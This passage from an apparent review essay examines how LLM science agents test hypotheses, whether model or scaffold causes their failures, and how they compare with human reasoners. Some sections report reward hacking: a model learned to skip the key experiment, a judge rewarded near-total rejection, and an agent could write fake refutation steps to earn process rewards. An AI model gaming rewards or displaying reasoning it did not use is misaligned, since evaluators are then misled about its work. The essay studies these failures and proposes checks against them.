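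*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses the same quantity as a training reward and can also count information gained in later steps. This could teach an agent to look for discriminating tests, which many of the failed runs in DiscoverPhysics lacked. But the calculation needs a set of possible hypotheses, and it gives an experiment no credit for showing that all of them are wrong. This matters because the most common cause of failure in the DiscoverPhysics worlds was never considering the right kind of law.

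### Learning to display the rewarded pattern

Training on correct answers can reinforce a bad method. In one of Lorup's families, the agent should intervene in a system to learn how its parts affect one another. On the hardest type of question in that family, the model answered without intervening in 5 of 23 runs before training and in 19 of 24 after. Success across the whole family rose only from 11.1% to 13.9%. Estimates made without an intervention fall within the accepted range 7% to 16% of the time. When a model rarely succeeds, these lucky answers can make up a large part of the successes it learns from.

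Lorup recommends training only on runs that include the key experiment. This would stop the agent from skipping it, but an agent could still run the experiment and ignore the result.

Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, similarly found that a model can learn to give correct verdicts without learning to check the analysis. In the tests, the model was told to act on an analysis with a statistical flaw, such as a missing group of respondents, but was not asked whether the analysis was sound. Training raised the share of correct refusals from 25% to 100% of 40 cases, and an automatic judge found that the trained model wrongly refused only 1.1% of sound claims. Yet the model almost never checked numbers or calculations, before or after training. It may have learned to recognise familiar kinds of flaw, which is useful but may not help with new kinds.

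The study also shows how easily an automatic reward can go wrong. Yin trained another version on mismatched claims and answers, which taught it to reject nearly everything. The judge model that had supplied the rewards rated 56.2% of this version's answers to flawed claims as correct. Raters in separate sessions rated only 5% as correct. Those raters were also language models, and Yin didn't record which ones, so the 5% figure still needs human confirmation.

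*SCI-PRM* (2026) trains a model to score every step of a scientific argument, including tool calls, and uses the scores as rewards. Its labels come from automatic annotation, so the agent may learn any systematic mistakes the annotator makes. Ríos-García and colleagues propose using their framework to train reasoning, which carries the same risk. An agent could earn credit for refutation-driven revision by writing that a result contradicts its hypothesis and then naming another hypothesis, even if the result had no influence on its reasoning. Evaluators could detect this by changing the result and checking whether the conclusion changes too.

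### The case for the model and the case for the scaffold

In the Corral study, Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that scaffold engineering alone can't repair the failures, because they found the same patterns and scores with both of their scaffolds. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* agrees, and says that even models with elaborate scaffolds don't reliably consider what the evidence would look like if their hypothesis were wrong. It bases this claim on the Corral study, and the two papers share two authors, Jablonka and Krishnan, so it adds an argument but no independent evidence.

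*Unsatz* offers stronger evidence that the failures lie in the model. In 268 of 490 failed episodes, the agent had already collected enough data that a program with the correct structure, fitted to those data, would have passed the hidden tests. In another experiment, four agents repeated 18 worlds with every hidden state made visible and still failed in 55 of 72 episodes. Better instruments would not have prevented these failures, because the agents had the observations but didn't find the equations.

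Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, argue for repairing these failures in the scaffold. They compare a language model to the unreliable components from which control engineers have long built reliable machines. Models tend to repeat an old plan without taking in the latest tool result, which Wang and colleagues call feedback blindness. Their remedy is a scaffold that makes the model respond to each result before it plans the next action. This is a position paper, so evidence for the remedy has to come from other work.

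Some of the evidence comes from experiments described earlier, in which CMBAgent's documentation, the control program in *Why Didn't It Check?* and the editor's warning among the 936 agents all led to corrections or better scores without any change to the base model.

Settings outside the model can also matter a great deal. Lorup ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 84 difficult worlds, first with its default reasoning effort and a tight limit on text per call, then with maximum effort and a limit 24 times as high. The model solved 32 worlds with the first settings and 57 with the second. An evaluator who saw only the first result could easily have blamed the model's scientific reasoning.

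Many failures involve both the model and the scaffold. Lorup also gave GPT-6.1 Sol long investigations in which old measurements disappeared from view, but the agent could save notes in a small notebook. Of 32 failed runs, 29 ended with room left in the notebook. A scaffold that saved every measurement would probably have prevented some of these failures, and so would a model that took better notes.

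The dispute conflates where a fault comes from with what can fix it. A scaffold may be able to force a model to test its claims even if the model has no habit of doing so. Corral's 1.5% figure can't rule this out, because neither of its scaffolds forces such tests. CMBAgent, in turn, doesn't show that a scaffold improves reasoning, because its documentation supplied facts that the agent lacked. Scaffolds look most promising against omissions, such as untested claims, unfetched evidence and lost notes. We have much less reason to expect them to supply a hypothesis that the model never generates.

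### An experiment that would separate them

Such an experiment would have to vary both the model and the scaffold. It could take a base model and a copy trained to test and revise hypotheses, and run each in two scaffolds. One scaffold would be a plain loop. The other would require a written prediction before each test, use an outside program to compare the prediction with the result, and block the final answer until any contradiction was resolved.

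Each change needs its own control. To test the training, another copy of the model should get the same amount of training but be rewarded only for correct answers. To test the strict scaffold, another version should prompt for the same records, with the same budget, but enforce nothing. The tasks should include both workflows and hidden laws, none of them from families used in training. The evaluators should also change some of the evidence to see whether the agents' conclusions change accordingly.

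If the model is the problem, training should raise success in both scaffolds, and the strict scaffold should do little for the untrained model. If the scaffold is the problem, the strict scaffold should bring the untrained model close to the trained one. The two could also reinforce each other, which the interaction would show:

(trained, strict − trained, plain) − (untrained, strict − untrained, plain)

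Each term is a success rate. A positive value would mean that enforcement helps the trained model more, much as the crystal protocol seemed to suit GPT-5.5 better than GPT-4.1.

With success rates near 50%, detecting a 10-percentage-point difference between two conditions takes about 400 independent runs per condition, and detecting an interaction of that size takes about 800. The crystal study had three runs per condition. Larger experiments shouldn't be prohibitively expensive, since Corral's main runs with Claude and GPT-4o cost about $7,500 in model fees, and Lorup's reinforcement learning took less than ten hours on a single graphics processor.

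## Human scientists as a comparison, and whether a sound result needs a sound process

The case for repairing agents' reasoning rests partly on the claim that if an agent ignores evidence, its process can't justify its result, even if the result is correct. Ríos-García and colleagues make this claim and also expect human scientists to do better than agents, though their study didn't test any.

### The argument from process

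The argument begins with the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. If an agent guesses "lead" and the sample contains lead, the agent has a true belief without justification, so it doesn't know that the sample contains lead. Most philosophers would accept this much.

Ríos-García and colleagues add that whether anyone is justified in believing a result depends on the process behind it. Kevin Jablonka, a team member, says in Science News that in science you typically can't trust a result unless you also trust how someone got it. This premise is harder to accept as stated, because a result can gain support later. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail, but chemists accept the structure because of the evidence that followed.

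The argument also needs a standard for a good process. Ríos-García and colleagues appeal to the norms that let science correct itself, such as testing hypotheses and revising them when the evidence goes against them. Their last premise is that agents break these norms, and the main evidence is that agents ignored at least one result in 68% of traces. But the argument applies to a run only if the agent ignored evidence that bore on the answer, and the published rates don't separate those runs from the rest.

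Even if every premise holds, it follows only that the agent's process doesn't justify the result. Something else could still justify it, such as a long record of correct answers or an independent check of the answer.

### Track records and independent checks

Reliabilists, such as the philosopher Alvin Goldman, hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A nurse can trust a thermometer, which doesn't reason, because someone has checked it against known temperatures. By the same standard, a laboratory could trust an agent that had correctly identified 300 known samples in a row, however strange its traces looked. If the agent's true error rate were 1%, it would have a 5% chance of such a streak (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the rate is probably lower.

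For Corral's hypothesis-driven tasks, this view mostly leads to the same verdict. Claude with ReAct named the right ions in only 28% of its runs at the broadest scope, so a reliabilist wouldn't trust it either. The two views differ on the catalyst-surface tasks. Claude solved all of them, so a reliabilist would give it more tasks of that kind, even though agents in workflow domains ignored evidence in 82% of traces.

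But a record of success applies only to similar cases, and research tends to move away from them. Ríos-García and colleagues say that an agent that ignores contrary evidence has unknown reliability on new problems. Suppose all 300 samples contained silver or lead, and the next one contains mercury(I). An agent that takes notice when the white solid turns black in ammonia has some protection against misidentifying it, unlike an agent that has only learned to tell silver from lead.

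An independent check doesn't depend on past cases, and computer-checked mathematics is the clearest example. An AI agent can write a proof in a formal language, and a checking program accepts each step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem and that the proof adds no extra assumptions. But nobody has to examine how the agent found the proof, because ignoring warnings during the search doesn't make the finished proof less valid.

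A laboratory finding is rarely checked as completely as a proof, mainly because a further observation can overturn a conclusion that earlier ones supported. A valid proof stays valid whatever else anyone learns, so evidence that the agent ignored can't undermine it. But if an agent reports the white solid and leaves out that it dissolved in hot water, a reader can confirm every sentence and still wrongly conclude that the sample contains silver.

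Laboratory results are also harder to check in practice than proofs. A proof file contains everything the checker needs, while a laboratory report describes past events and a sample that may be used up. Repeating the experiment takes time, and a second team that uses the same contaminated reagent may repeat the mistake. Some findings are easier to check. A chemist can make a proposed molecule and compare its spectrum with the measured one. But the only real check on an ion identification is a fresh analysis, so the agent has saved little work.

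### What it costs to ignore a result

Suppose an agent gives its hypothesis H an 80% chance of being true and a single rival the other 20%. It then gets a result E, which has a probability of 0.1 if H is true and 0.9 if the rival is. By Bayes' rule, the probability of H should now be

P(H | E) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

An agent that ignores E still believes H at 80% and submits it, although the rival is now more than twice as likely.

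Over many such investigations, an agent that always kept H would be right 80% of the time, and one that switched to the rival whenever E appeared would be right 90% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9). The test can halve the error rate, but the first agent runs it and gains nothing. An evaluator who saw only the first agent's final answers would see a respectable-looking 80% accuracy and couldn't tell that the agent had ignored the evidence.

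How far an agent's confidence should fall depends on how well the result separates the hypotheses and how confident the agent was beforehand. If E had a probability of 0.4 under H and 0.6 under the rival, confidence in H should fall only from 80% to 73%, and the agent should still submit H. After the stronger result, confidence that began at 99% should fall only to about 92%. An agent that keeps its hypothesis after a contrary result therefore hasn't necessarily ignored the result, because its confidence should fall but its answer may rightly stay the same.

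### When it is reasonable to keep a theory

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis on its own. The prediction also relies on assumptions about the instruments, the sample and the surrounding theory. When the prediction fails, scientists can't tell by logic alone whether the hypothesis or one of these assumptions is wrong.

Suppose a scientist is 95% sure of a hypothesis and, independently, 80% sure that an instrument works. If the hypothesis is true and the instrument works, a certain reading can't occur. Otherwise it occurs half the time. If the reading occurs, the scientist's confidence should fall to 79% in the hypothesis and 17% in the instrument, so the sensible next step is to check the instrument.

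Working scientists have defended this kind of patience. *Multiple Space Search in Scientific Discovery* (Schunn and Klahr, 2000) quotes Francis Crick recalling James Watson's view that no good model accounts for all the facts, because some of the data are bound to be misleading or wrong.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos described how scientists protect the core of a theory by changing less central assumptions. He called these changes progressive if they yield new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away a failed prediction. In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. They kept the laws, proposed an unseen planet, and found Neptune close to the calculated position. When Mercury also strayed, Urbain Le Verrier, who had predicted Neptune's position, proposed another planet, Vulcan. Astronomers never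 confirmed it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit with general relativity. Both proposals were reasonable because a telescope could test them, but it would have been unreasonable to keep relying on Vulcan after decades of failed searches.

Chinn and Brewer (1992), in *Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data*, describe a much worse defence. One of Galileo's opponents believed that the moon was a perfect sphere. He looked through Galileo's telescope and conceded that he saw mountains, but declared that they lay inside a sphere of perfectly transparent crystal, a claim that nothing he could see through the telescope would have counted against.

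Keeping a theory despite a conflicting result is therefore reasonable if the scientist has good earlier evidence for it, attributes the conflict to something testable, and then tests that explanation. It is unreasonable if the explanation has failed its tests or could never have accounted for the result. Claude was unreasonable to keep the isopropyl ester in Corral, because an inaccurate simulation couldn't explain the missing hydrogens.

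A scientist may also have no explanation and keep the problem in mind. According to Chinn and Brewer, André-Marie Ampère did this for over two years with one of his own experiments, until he could modify his theory of electrodynamics to account for it. A Corral graph of those two years would probably show a contradiction without repair, just as Claude's does. The template doesn't distinguish a problem the scientist still intends to solve from one the agent has dismissed.

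### How people test hypotheses

Ríos-García and colleagues say that a human practitioner would adapt their reasoning to the task, and co-author Krishnan told Science News that scientists change their minds as needed. In experiments, people have reasoned less well than these claims suggest, though most participants were students.

*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) introduced the 2, 4, 6 game, which researchers now also give to language models. In the study, 29 psychology students tried to find a hidden rule, which was that the numbers increase. They wrote down a reason for each triple they tried and announced the rule when they felt highly confident.

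Only six students were right the first time they announced a rule. Another 22 announced a wrong rule, and 15 of them had tried no triples that conflicted with their stated ideas. For each student, Wason divided the number of conflicting triples by the number of compatible ones. This ratio averaged 1.79 among the six who were right and 0.24 among the 22 who were wrong. The successful students also tried more triples before announcing a rule, eight on average compared with fewer than four.

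Students did not always give up a rule after hearing that it was wrong. In 16 of 31 cases, their next triple still fitted the rejected rule. Some students only reworded the rule. One announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. After hearing that this was wrong, she announced that the third number was the second plus the difference between the first two. Both rules describe equally spaced numbers in her examples.

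Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that testing cases that fit one's hypothesis is often a good strategy. They call this positive testing. It fails in Wason's game, where the usual guess is narrower than the rule. But many real hypotheses concern something rare, and are roughly the right size. Let t be the share of cases that have the property in question. If the hypothesis picks out the same share, then

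chance that a negative test refutes it = chance that a positive test refutes it × t / (1 − t)

Suppose a disease affects 1% of people, and a doctor's hypothesis picks out 1% of people, half of whom have the disease. Examining someone the hypothesis picks out, which is a positive test, has a 50% chance of exposing a mistake. Examining someone it rules out has a chance of only about 0.5%, because the missed patients are spread among the other 99%. When the hypothesis picks out the same share of people as have the disease, positive tests are more likely to expose a mistake whenever that share is below one half.

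This argument is mathematical and doesn't show that people choose their tests for this reason. But it does mean that a high share of positive tests isn't enough to show that someone is biased. Bertolazzi and colleagues use that share to measure confirmation bias in language models, which suits their word game but wouldn't suit every task.

How people test a hypothesis also depends on where it comes from. In the experiments in *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, when students judged hypotheses they hadn't had to generate, they did look for evidence against them.

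Dunbar and Klahr (1988), in *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes*, used a task closer to laboratory work. Twenty students with programming experience learned to program a toy robot tank, then had to find out what its "repeat" key did. The key took a number N and repeated the last N instructions once. None of the students began with the right idea, and 17 assumed N was the number of repetitions. Yet 19 found the answer within the 45 minutes allowed, after running about 18 programs on average.

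The students did not always follow the textbook method, and ran 28% of their experiments without stating any hypothesis. Such exploration can look undisciplined in a trace, but 13 of the 20 discovered the rule from the result of an experiment rather than by thinking of it first.

Dunbar and Klahr then gave the task to 22 children aged 8 to 11. Only two found the rule, though 14 were certain they had. In both groups, 17% of the programs came from the most informative part of the range, so the children didn't fail for lack of informative experiments. The groups differed in how they treated the results. Adults rarely dropped a hypothesis after one contrary result, but they tried to understand the discrepancy. Children tended to misread or ignore the result, then run another experiment they expected to succeed. This is evidence non-uptake, and here it accompanied failure, although the children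 also knew less than the adults.

### How people respond to contrary evidence

Chinn and Brewer list seven responses to evidence that contradicts a theory. A person can ignore the evidence, reject it, declare it irrelevant to the theory, set it aside for later, reinterpret it, make a minor change to the theory, or give the theory up.

They tested this list on 54 undergraduates, who read that a meteor had killed the dinosaurs. Some students read five pages of varied evidence for the theory, and the others read about a single finding. Both groups then read two pieces of contrary evidence and a rival theory that volcanoes caused the extinction. The students rated how strongly they believed each claim and explained their ratings.

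Students most often rejected the contrary evidence, doing so in 57% of responses among those who had read the longer text and 54% among the others. They changed their theory in 23% and 39% of responses, respectively. By the end, those who had read more evidence still preferred the meteor theory (7.2 to 4.3 on a ten-point scale), while the others preferred the volcano theory (6.1 to 4.5).

Many of the rejections may have been sound. One piece of contrary evidence came from a small laboratory model, and a student objected that the Earth is much too big and different for a small rock to represent it. Chinn and Brewer had also planted information in some of the texts that students could use to reject or reinterpret the evidence, but hardly anyone used it. They suggested that the students relied on what they already knew, and noted that this explanation was itself a reinterpretation. *An Empirical-Test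 of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* (Chinn and Brewer, 1998) tested their list of responses again, found general support for it, and added an eighth.

None of the students' responses counted as ignoring the evidence, but the students had to rate and explain every piece, which left little opportunity to ignore it. Most agents in Corral didn't have to do this, so the students' 0% doesn't show that people are more attentive than agents.

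Evidence about working scientists is less uniform. In *How Scientists Reason*, a study of an immunology laboratory, Baker (1994) notes that people in science-like experiments often ignore findings that conflict with their hypotheses, while other research has found that people concentrate on the unexpected. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn report that historical case studies are mixed too. Michael Faraday, for example, looked for confirmation early in an investigation and disconfirmation later, so a record of only his first few weeks could make him look biased.

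### Comparing people with agents

A fair comparison would apply the same labels to people's records and agents' traces. Some research comes close. Jhaveri and colleagues measured language models with Wason's ratio of conflicting to compatible tests. Qwen3-32B's ratios, given earlier, were 0.50 without extended reasoning and 0.14 with it, compared with 0.24 for Wason's unsuccessful students and 1.79 for the successful ones. But Wason's students all faced a single rule, and the ratio covers only the choice of tests. Li and colleagues applied the reasoning labels described earlier to both models' reasoning and 54 records of people thinking aloud. But the models had no tools, so the study doesn't show how agents and people compare when they run experiments.

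Without a common scheme, similar percentages can measure different things. Corral found refutation-driven revision in 26% of traces, and Chinn and Brewer's students changed their theory in 31% of responses (29 of 93). Corral's figure counts all traces, while the students' counts only responses to contrary evidence, so the similarity doesn't show that agents are about as open-minded as students. The available figures also can't show that agents reason worse than scientists, or that their faults are merely human ones.

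Even a successful person might look careless under Corral's scheme. Dunbar and Klahr print the full record of one student who solved the robot task quickly. In his second experiment, the robot paused for twice as long as the program specified, because the key had repeated the last instruction. He said "guess that was it", then said he had no idea. Moments later he proposed that the key repeats the last step. The result almost certainly gave him the idea, but he never said so, and an annotator who left out uncertain links could record the result as unused.

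The comparison also has to put humans and agents under the same conditions. Ríos-García and colleagues point out that human scientists work under peer review, replication and the risk to their reputation, and agents do not. Some of the reliability of human science therefore comes from scientists catching each other's mistakes. Comparing a lone agent with published human research gives the humans credit for this help. It would be fairer to give chemists and agents the same samples, tools and budget, and to have both work alone or both work with a reviewer.

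Such a study would still have to rely on what people say while they work, which is as incomplete as an agent's written reasoning. The laboratory log avoids this problem because it would show which test a person or agent ran after a contrary result and whether their final answer changed.
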